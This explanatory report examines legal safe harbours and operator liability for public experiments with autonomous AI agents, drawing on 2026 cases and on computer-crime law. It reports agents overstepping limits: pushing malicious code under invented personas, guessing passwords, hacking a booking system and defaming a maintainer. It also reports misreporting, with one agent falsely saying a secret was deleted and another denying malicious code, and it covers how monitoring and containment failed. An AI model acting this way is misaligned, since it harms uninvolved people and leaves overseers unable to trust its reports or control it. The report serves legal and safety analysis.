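# Safe harbours for deploying risky autonomous agents in public experiments

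## Public experiments with autonomous agents and what a safe harbour is

Artists, academic researchers and security testers sometimes release AI agents onto the open internet to find out, or to show others, what the agents will do there. The agents write to strangers, open accounts and spend money, and occasionally they harm people who never agreed to take part. Some people think the law should treat someone who ran such an agent to learn something differently from anyone else whose agent does harm. They usually ask for a safe harbour, a rule or promise that protects conduct from a stated liability if stated conditions are met.

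Prosecutors and companies already offer safe harbours to people who probe computer systems for flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to do the same for independent testers of their models. They argued that companies' terms of service forbid much of this testing, so honest researchers hold back for fear of losing their accounts or ending up in court. Their proposal involves a tester and the company whose product is being tested, and the company can agree to the test. An agent acting on the open internet also affects the inboxes, websites and reputations of strangers, and no company can agree on their behalf.

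### Agents, operators and outsiders

An autonomous agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, a browser or a payment account, without a person approving each step. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the American policy group ARI, similarly defines agents by their ability to reach complex goals with little direct supervision. The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and gives it its goal, tools and accounts. The developer is the company that made the model the agent runs on. Operators and developers often don't know each other, since anyone with a credit card can rent a model.

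In a small public experiment in 2026, an operator gave an agent a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that sum into $10. The agent had three rules: it must not borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or defeat identity checks, or claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked. It set up its own mail server, tried to join several forums and payment sites, and wrote to the security expert Bruce Schneier about the obstacles it met. Schneier (2026) printed the message in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The agent described itself as an instance of Claude, which makes Anthropic the developer.

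Schneier was an outsider, meaning a person or organisation that is affected by an experiment but did not agree to take part in it. So were the moderators of a forum that deleted one of the agent's posts because the account was less than a week old. Spillover harm is harm that an experiment does to outsiders. In this case, it seems to have been a few minutes of other people's time. Looser rules might have led to more harm, because an agent that needs five dollars by tomorrow can beg for the money or cheat someone out of it.

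That trial was a public experiment because the agent could act on people or systems outside the experimenter's control, and the purpose was to learn or show something. In a contained test, the agent can affect only systems the experimenter controls and people who have agreed to take part. The distinction depends on what the agent can reach, whatever the experimenter intended, so an experimenter can run a public experiment by mistake. In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test escaped their confined environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to an AFP report published by eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). An agent in a British government safety test sent malicious files to real people, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026).

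The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to the text in the legislation database ETO AGORA, the Act does not apply to research and testing on an AI system before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

### Who wants protection

Artists mostly want to show something. Kevin Esherick has stopped making art for a year and handed his practice to an agent that reads his daily notes and develops new projects in his style. He said in an interview that he wanted to experience first-hand what it is like when a machine takes over skilled work (Meier, *What Happens When an Artist Stops Making Art for a Year*). Little of this affects outsiders, though Esherick did carry out the agent's idea of hinting online that an anonymous artist would attend an event, and people there spent the evening looking for the artist. Other artists went further in 2014, when they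 sent out a shopping bot that bought illegal drugs. A work like this can succeed without producing any finding, so it is hard to state its value in terms that a judge could weigh against somebody's loss.

Academic researchers want findings that other people can use. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with and against agents that had email and control of a computer, to see which failures would appear. The learning value of such work is how much its results improve decisions. A finding that leads a developer to fix a flaw has much more learning value than a fifth demonstration of the same flaw.

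A red-teamer attacks or provokes a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Longpre and colleagues note that a red team in the security trade was a group authorised to imitate an attacker, while in AI the term has come to include outside testers who may not have anyone's consent. Red teams in the older sense had little need for a safe harbour because they already had permission.

None of these occupations requires a licence, and the boundaries between them are unclear. Journalists test AI systems too. Goldman's *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'* recounts how OpenAI, in its litigation with the New York Times, described the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT as "hacking", while the newspaper's lawyer said it was simply using the product to look for evidence of copying. After an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer, its anonymous operator explained that he had thought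 of the whole thing as a kind of "social experiment", as the programmer relates in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Anyone can say that after the fact, so a safe harbour that accepted the label alone would cover nearly every careless operator.

### Crimes, civil claims and broken terms of service

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a draft from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce started from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable. The taskforce is an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme in which three Harvard scholars compare the position to that of dogs and their owners. A risky system under human control is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation and whose owner pays when it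 bites. Operators and developers, however, can face three kinds of liability.

Criminal liability is liability to the state. A prosecutor brings the case and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and the penalty is a fine or prison. For most serious offences, the prosecutor must prove both the act and a state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. The state of mind is difficult to prove when an agent is involved, because the operator may not have known what it was about to do. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP, as quoted by eNCA, that a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack would probably fail because the company would have to have been at least reckless.

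Under civil liability, the person harmed sues for compensation and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Proving carelessness is often enough. In England, a victim of AI-related harm might rely on contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation or defamation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), which summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement. Lawyers disagree about how far liability extends beyond the operator. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University says the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for those who host and deploy the models. The Taskforce found that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee, as Legal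 IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports. Where that view holds, an outsider who cannot recover compensation from the operator may be unable to recover it from anyone else.

A company can sue a user who breaches its terms of service, but it will more often close the account, which can end a researcher's project. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes researchers who must either wait on access programmes without getting a reply or break company policy and risk losing their accounts. In the United States, federal prosecutors will not treat such a breach by itself as a computer crime. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy gives the example of using a false name on a social network that forbids false names. But if the site's owner then sends a clear written demand to stop, prosecutors will regard any further access as unauthorised.

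One run of an agent can raise all three. Suppose an agent opens a forum account under an invented name against the forum's rules, guesses an administrator's password, and posts a false accusation of fraud. The forum can ban the operator, a prosecutor may investigate the password guessing, and the person accused can sue for defamation. Protecting the operator from one of these consequences doesn't protect them from the other two.

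### Forms that protection can take

| Form | Who grants it | Does it stop a prosecution? | Does it stop a lawsuit by an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging policy | A prosecuting authority | Usually, but the accused cannot enforce it | No |
| Statutory defence | A legislature | Not the charge, though it can defeat it in court | Only if the Act extends to civil claims |
| Promise not to sue | A company | No | No, only a suit by that company |
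| Ethics approval | An ethics review board | No | No |
| Regulator's permit | A regulator | No, it lifts the regulator's own fines | No |
| Full immunity | A legislature | Yes | Yes |

A charging policy is a prosecutor's published statement of which cases it will not bring. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors to decline a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the evidence shows that the accused was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. Good-faith research is, broadly, testing done to find and fix flaws in a way meant to avoid harm, though each safe harbour defines it a little differently. The policy does not change the law, and the department states that it creates no enforceable rights. Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* points out that the policy also does not affect civil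 suits under the Act.

A statutory defence is stronger because it is written into the Act and a court must apply it. However, the accused may already have been arrested and faced months of legal bills before a judge or jury hears it. A defence also differs from a finding that an Act does not apply. The US Copyright Office, for example, found that the federal ban on breaking digital locks does not cover some common ways of testing AI models. That finding helps a researcher who receives a legal threat, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* stresses that it is not an exemption and that other techniques may still break that law or others.

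A company that promises not to sue gives up its own legal claims. Longpre and colleagues distinguish a legal safe harbour, under which the company will not sue, from a technical one, under which it will not suspend the tester's account. Testers need both, because a company that has agreed not to sue can still end a study by cutting off access.

Ethics approval is permission from a committee that must review research on people before it starts. In the US, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). Universities require the approval, but it gives researchers little legal protection. The committee has no power over prosecutors or courts, though a researcher sued by an outsider for negligence could cite the review as a sign of care. Artists and freelance red-teamers mostly have no such committee to apply to.

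A regulator's permit usually takes the form of a regulatory sandbox, in which the regulator supervises a trial and relaxes some rules for it. Article 57, in the EU AI Act's *Chapter VI*, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. The hope is that sandboxes will lead to better rules and safer products, but the World Bank has warned that the administrative burden could outweigh the gains, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Under the EU AI Act's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, participants who keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith face no administrative fines, but they remain liable for any damage the experiment does to third parties.

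Full immunity would prevent both prosecution and lawsuits by victims. The closest current proposals are federal and state bills in the United States that would create liability safe harbours for AI. ARI, which examined these bills, would prefer to combine safe harbours with compensation that victims can claim without proving fault. This answers the objection that immunity alone leaves injured outsiders uncompensated. When a US government agency asked for views on AI accountability, some respondents doubted that safe harbours for harm from AI systems were appropriate, while a number wanted one for researchers making genuine efforts to evaluate those systems, according to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*. These positions are compatible, because a law could protect researchers from lawsuits by the companies they test and still require them to compensate third parties they harm.

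### Five questions to ask of any safe harbour

The term "safe harbour" covers very different things, so it helps to ask the same questions of each: who qualifies, what conduct is covered, on what conditions, which liability is lifted, and who decides. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a promise not to sue, is short enough to use as an example. HackerOne runs programmes through which companies receive reports of security flaws.

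Anyone can qualify, even without a degree or an employer. The safe harbour covers testing an AI system for flaws or unintended outcomes, provided that the company making the promise owns or controls the system. Testers must work in a way designed to avoid harm, use what they learn mainly for safety, and report it to the company while the programme is active. Testers who withhold findings until someone pays may lose this protection. The company waives any terms of service that would prevent the research, and promises not to sue testers or report them. If somebody else sues, the company will, on request, make known that the research was in good faith, but its promise does not bind third parties. The company makes the first judgement of what counts as good faith, and it asks testers to check with it before doing anything doubtful.

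Even if Anthropic had made such a promise, it would give the operator of the ten-dollar agent almost no protection. It might excuse a breach of Anthropic's own terms if the operator was looking for flaws in Claude and reported them, but the forums and mail hosts that the agent tried to use could still bring any claims they had.

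## Three agent experiments of 2026: what they taught and whom they reached

Other agents released in 2026 had more time, more powerful tools or more dangerous goals than the ten-dollar agent, which took up a few minutes of strangers' time. Three of these experiments left detailed enough records to compare what people learned with what happened to outsiders. A university group let colleagues attack six agents for two weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of seven models on machines connected to the open internet. An anonymous operator sent out an agent to fix other people's software, and the agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who rejected its work. All three were public experiments, but only the software-fixing agent's task involved dealing with strangers.

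### Six agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos*, a group led from Northeastern University set up six agents in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to messaging services, long-term memory and timers that can start tasks unprompted. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a rented server), on which it could run almost any command. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions.

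The researchers first gave the agents the names of colleagues and told them to send each one a greeting. Then they invited everyone in the lab and interested collaborators to try to break the agents, and twenty researchers took part. One example proves that a failure is possible, so the group reported eleven case studies and did not estimate how often an agent would go wrong.

Many of the failures came from agents obeying people who had no authority over them. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them about other people's business, and then the full text of nine. The group had planted an invented man's bank details, medical information and social security number in another agent's mailbox. That agent refused a request for the number but later disclosed everything. A researcher asked an agent called Doug to arrange a meeting with its operator. Doug treated the request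 as suspicious and refused, but gave away the operator's private email address.

The agents also wasted their operators' money. A researcher told two of them to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for about an hour. When asked to monitor a file, one agent started two programs with no end point and reported that it had finished.

In one case, a researcher told an agent called Ash a secret, then pressed Ash to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own mail setup instead, with the researcher's approval but not its operator's, and reported that the secret was gone. Its operator then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. This may be the study's most useful result for anyone planning a public experiment, because it shows that an operator who relies on an agent's own account of its work can miss harm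 to outsiders entirely.

Little of this affected outsiders. The man with the leaked social security number didn't exist, and the operator who had to reinstall Ash's mail was part of the study. The clearest exception began when that operator asked Ash to sum up the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account of the affair on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. The researchers heard about this from acquaintances outside the lab. The secret had come from a volunteer, but if a stranger had sent it, the same request would have published that stranger's private business.

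The greetings carried a smaller risk of the same kind. Agents sometimes failed to find a colleague's correct email address until a researcher stepped in, and a greeting sent to the wrong address could have reached a stranger.

One weakness of the design is that it gave untrusted people direct access to the agents' chat channels, which the researchers acknowledge goes against OpenClaw's security advice. A critic could fairly object that they used a personal assistant as a public help desk and then recorded the predictable results. The researchers answer that agents deployed in public will inevitably meet people who try to manipulate them.

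The other weakness is that the agents had limited autonomy. People initiated most of their actions, and agents told to act alone usually came back to ask for more detail. One operator, alarmed by an apparently endless conversation between two of their agents, took one of them down. It turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. The study is therefore better evidence of what agents do when people manipulate them than of what they do when left alone.

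### The UK government's hacking test

AISI tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it compared a new cyber range with an older one by running seven models on them. A cyber range is a simulated network where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted to see the most the models could do, so it switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests and gave the agents open internet access for downloading tools.

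In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried the permitted approach first and failed. It then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that the simulated network might depend on. It chose a real project whose developer had nothing to do with the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The agent submitted a change containing malicious code and invented several people to press the project's maintainers to accept it. When a member of the public warned openly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and kept trying until it reached its text limit.

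Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being instructed to. In the same effort, the agent sent strangers malicious files and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools to find.

Altogether, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run. Dividing by the number of runs gives these rates:

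| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run | Runs with any such action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 0.40 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 0.06 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 19 | 0.16 | 10 | 8% |

By either measure, the rate for Mythos 5 was about seven times that for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a difference this large in the share of runs would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort, so the share of runs is a better guide than the number of actions.

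The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten would get through nine runs without incident 39% of the time. The rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because the public doesn't get these models with the filters off.

AISI gave several causes. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. Pinsent Masons, citing the institute's technical report, points out that AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so the instructions ruled out the intended solution. Those errors can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything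 they needed to solve the task properly.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. With the filters off as well, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. His criticism is reasonable, since AISI reports that it already uses finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new models, according to Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe, because much of AISI's report concerns its own mistakes.

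Outsiders prevented much of the potential harm. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public tested it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access, according to Willison's account of the technical report. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. The institute admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

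AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. That seems right if harm means a compromised system or stolen data. It is too generous if harm also includes the time maintainers spent dealing with people who didn't exist, or the risk to a stranger who ran the agent's code out of caution. Counting those, there was a little spillover harm, and it stayed small partly through luck.

The institute handled the aftermath well. It told GitHub and other affected parties, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users, and published its report on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem. It announced tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar undetected behaviour. According to Anthropic, open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.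 In an October post, AISI (2026) adopted the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

AISI also planned an outside review by METR, a research organisation whose *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had examined the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That review was still to come when XenoSpectrum covered the case in late October.

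### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because matplotlib requires the involvement of a human who understands the new code. The agent researched his past contributions and personal information, then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh wrote on his blog, The Shamblog, that the post presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised and continued to send code to other projects.

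The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. He described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work, and he gave it little day-to-day guidance. When the agent told him about a comment on its code, he usually told it to answer without asking him, according to his statement on The Shamblog.

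The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. He says that when the agent passed on negative feedback, he only told it to act more professionally. He also released the agent's personality file, which described it as a god of scientific programming and told it not to back down if it was right. The file's only real rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was allowed. He apologised to Shambaugh if the experiment had harmed him. He did not explain why he kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

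Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the post without being told to. He suspects that once the story had spread, the operator found the results too interesting to stop. But he doesn't think it matters much whether the agent acted on its own, since either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. He worries that an employer's AI system might one day find the post while reviewing a job application and label him a bigot.

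There were signs that the attack had worked. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reported that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where somebody had linked directly to the agent's blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story, using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

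This was a poor experiment. The operator had no plan for stopping and nothing to compare the agent with. He also switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. That makes it hard to attribute the post to any one model, so a developer would learn little about what to fix. The task was also a bad test of the original question, because Matplotlib's maintainers had set it aside for newcomers to learn on and later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making.

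Most of what the public learned came from Shambaugh, whom the agent had attacked. He published the first account, asked the operator to come forward, and analysed the personality file when it came out. The operator supplied the file and a description of his setup only after Shambaugh asked for them. If a court or regulator has to weigh what the experiment taught, it would be odd to credit the operator for Shambaugh's work.

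### Why the agents reached outsiders

All three experimenters ran their agents on virtual machines, mainly to protect themselves. The Northeastern group wanted to keep the agents away from personal computers, AISI wanted to isolate them from its other systems, and MJ Rathbun's setup kept the operator's personal data from leaking. AISI reports that none of its agents escaped or tried to. However, according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic's later review found that in six of eight other runs the model had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. The agents reached outsiders without escaping, through email, GitHub and public websites, all of which the experimenters had given them or left open.

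Using a virtual machine is therefore poor evidence that an experimenter took care to protect other people. The controls that protect outsiders are limits on where an agent can send things and whom it can contact, and these are also the most likely to interfere with an interesting result. For example, an agent that can only write drafts for its operator to send can't publish libel itself, but the experiment won't show much about how agents behave in public.

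In each experiment, the worst behaviour began after the agent got stuck. Ash had no way to delete an email, Mythos 5 had failed at the permitted approach, and a maintainer had just rejected MJ Rathbun's code. Three cases can't establish a rule, especially since people wrote about them because something went wrong. But AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. If so, an unattended agent is most dangerous when it has run out of legitimate options, and operators should pay the most attention then.

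Clearer instructions might have helped, but probably less than one would hope. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with the faulty instructions, the model tried to attack the route those instructions prohibited. This was an unusually hard test of obedience, because an agent that followed the rules could not succeed. Still, a written list of prohibitions shows what an operator wanted but is weak evidence that the agent would comply. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to be offensive, but the rest of the file encouraged it to speak its mind and stand its ground.

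Supervision made more difference. In the Northeastern study, people were talking to the agents most of the time, which is probably why so few problems spread beyond the study. MJ Rathbun's operator had set up the agent so that it wouldn't bother him. AISI had people who could stop the agents within an hour, but no system to alert them promptly when they needed to.

According to XenoSpectrum, follow-up analyses of the AISI incident found that models which recognised the harm early attacked less often, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. An operator who checks the logs at the end of the week may therefore find an attack that could have been prevented only in its first few minutes.

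### What contained tests can and cannot show

The Northeastern group could have kept nearly all of its study contained. The attackers were volunteers, and much of the sensitive information was invented. A private copy of Moltbook would have been enough to show that Ash would write publicly about a secret. Only the "arrests" list required the real site, and the researchers learned very little from it that an operator or developer could use.

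AISI's case is harder to judge. Its agents needed tools from the internet but did not need to write to anyone, so the discovery that Mythos 5 would deceive real people was an accident. AISI researchers then tried to reproduce the behaviour safely by placing the model in simulated copies of the original test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

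So a contained test can reproduce this behaviour, at least once somebody knows what to look for, but it is less good at showing what the behaviour means. If a model attacks a simulated maintainer after reasoning that the maintainer isn't real, its developer can reply that the model was correct and would have left a real person alone. The July incident undermines that reply, because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way about real people and attacked them. This is probably the most valuable finding from the three experiments, and a simulation could not have produced it.

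This doesn't mean that anyone should repeat the experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning shows that it suspects a simulation. An evaluator who accepts this advice has much less reason to expose real people to the next model. Evaluators would learn little from a second incident like this one, while the danger would grow with the model's abilities.

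Good behaviour in a contained test is harder to interpret. Both Anthropic and AISI found that newer models did far less of what Mythos 5 had done. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a better simulation may fool it for a while, but nobody can be sure that the model was fooled.

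This is a serious argument for observing agents in the real world, but it supports something milder than most public experiments. Developers and operators could learn a good deal from the records of agents that already do ordinary work for customers with the usual safeguards on. Nobody needs to give an agent a hacking task and an open internet connection to find out how it treats strangers when it thinks no one is testing it.

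Containment can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, according to XenoSpectrum. Anthropic considers this case about as serious as the AISI incident.

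Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of tests that had also had internet access. The fourth case dated from January 2026 and was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Four failures among that many transcripts is a low rate, but few artists or independent researchers could search on that scale, and most would never learn that a test they thought was contained had reached the public internet. A simpler precaution is to check before the test starts that the agent can't reach an outside address.

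MJ Rathbun's case comes closest to showing how outsiders react, which only a public experiment could reveal. A contained test could have shown that an agent with that personality file would write an angry post about someone who rejected its code, but not that a news site would add fabricated quotations to the story or that strangers would join in on the agent's side.

Some of this could still be studied with consent. A researcher could pay people to read an agent's attack on a fictional maintainer and ask whom they believe, which would give a more reliable figure than Shambaugh's rough count of comments. But people who know they are in a study may read more carefully than people scrolling past an argument, and no volunteer can stand in for a newsroom that publishes a mistake under deadline. An experimenter who wants to observe those reactions as they happen has to involve people who don't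 know they are taking part.

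## The operator's liability when no exemption applies

MJ Rathbun's operator said he never told it to attack anyone, and AISI never asked its models to write to strangers. A safe harbour would add little for them if the law already excuses people for what their agents do without being told to. In criminal law, whether it does depends mainly on the mental element, the state of mind that an offence requires. People act intentionally when they mean to bring something about, and knowingly when they are aware of the relevant facts, such as not having permission. They act recklessly when they see a serious risk and unreasonably take it. Someone who should have seen a risk but didn't is only negligent, which is rarely enough for a serious crime but often enough for a civil claim.

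### The Morris worm

*United States v. Morris* (1991), a Second Circuit appeal, concerned a computer experiment that got out of control long before AI agents existed. In the autumn of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. He had discovered security flaws in software that many networked computers used. To demonstrate them, he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without help.

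The worm could enter a computer in four ways: by exploiting a flaw in an email program, by exploiting a flaw in a program for looking up users, by using the access that some machines gave to trusted ones, or by guessing passwords. Morris wanted it to spread widely without anyone noticing, so he designed it to use little computing time and to check each machine for an existing copy before adding another. He worried that programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy. He therefore had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one, but he badly underestimated how often the worm would check.

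Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. Copies piled up, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so congested that it arrived too late. The estimated cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

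Under the law at the time, it was a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby damage information or block its use, if this caused losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, so prosecutors had to prove that he meant to stop people using their computers. The court disagreed. The 1984 version of the law had a mental element before both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress kept only the one before the access. Congress had wanted to protect people who access someone else's files by accident, and requiring intentional access was enough to do that. Morris had intentionally accessed the computers without authorisation, so he was guilty whether or not he meant to do damage.

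Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his existing access, since he held legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had used holes in the email and lookup programs to reach machines where he had no account, which was nothing like the programs' intended purpose.

The trial judge sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision. He later became a tenured professor at MIT and a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*. In 1996, another appeals court also rejected the argument that the offence, by then amended, required intent to cause damage, as the legal scholar Orin Kerr notes in the *NYU Law Review*.

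Like the operator of an agent, Morris released something that found its own targets and that he could not call back. But he wrote the break-in methods himself, so he clearly intended the worm to enter other people's machines. With an agent, whether the operator intended such access is often disputed.

### One break-in under American and British law

Congress has since split the damage offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act into three. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) covers people who deliberately cause damage by sending a program or command, (B) covers those who break in and recklessly cause damage, and (C) covers those who break in and cause damage, whatever their state of mind about the damage. Morris's conduct would fall at least under (C), which carries up to a year in prison for a first offence. A separate offence, section 1030(a)(2), covers breaking in and obtaining information.

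In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, with a maximum of ten years.

Suppose an agent enters a stranger's server without permission, copies a file, and overloads the server so that it stops working for an afternoon. The operator's guilt depends on what they had in mind:

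| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Operator ordered the entry | Operator foresaw a risk of it | Operator did not foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (a)(2) | Intentional unauthorised access that obtains information | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| US (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending code or commands, and intending damage | Guilty only if the operator wanted damage | Not guilty | Not guilty |
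| US (a)(5)(B) | Intentional unauthorised access, and recklessness about damage | Guilty if the operator saw a serious risk of damage | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| US (a)(5)(C) | Intentional unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| UK section 1 | Intent to secure access, knowing that it is unauthorised | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
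| UK section 3 | An act the person knows is unauthorised, with intent or recklessness about impairing a computer | Guilty if the operator wanted the outage or saw a risk of it | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |

An operator who orders a break-in is in much the same position as a person who does it by hand, because section 3 of the British Act expressly covers causing an act as well as doing it. The order does not have to name a server. "Find a company with weak passwords and show me what you can get" would be enough, since under the Act the intent need not concern any particular computer, and Morris was convicted even though he never chose his targets individually.

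An operator who did not foresee the break-in is usually not liable for these offences. In Australia, a man told his agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. Axios reports that the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place. The man did not ask for a hack, and if he had no idea the agent would break in, he lacked the intent that all of these offences require.

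Liability is hardest to determine when the operator knows that the agent sometimes breaks into other systems when it gets stuck, but runs it anyway in the hope that it won't this time. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish of the law firm Ballard Spahr suggest that a company might be reckless under (a)(5)(B) if it runs a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks. But recklessness in that offence concerns the damage. The prosecutor must still prove intentional access without authorisation, and running an agent despite the risk that it will break into a system is different from intending it to do so.

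No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. In both precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite, the defendant meant to reach the system involved. Morris meant to reach other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim under the Act proceed against a carmaker that had meant to reach the car's system with a remote software update but had not intended the damage the update caused.

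A prosecutor would have a better case if the operator was practically certain that the agent would break in. In England, a jury may find that a person intended a result if it was virtually certain to follow and the person knew that. Ryan Calo told AFP that a company would have to be "substantially certain the crime would occur" and go ahead anyway, according to eNCA. He called this recklessness, but it is stricter than the usual test for recklessness, which requires only awareness of a serious and unjustified risk.

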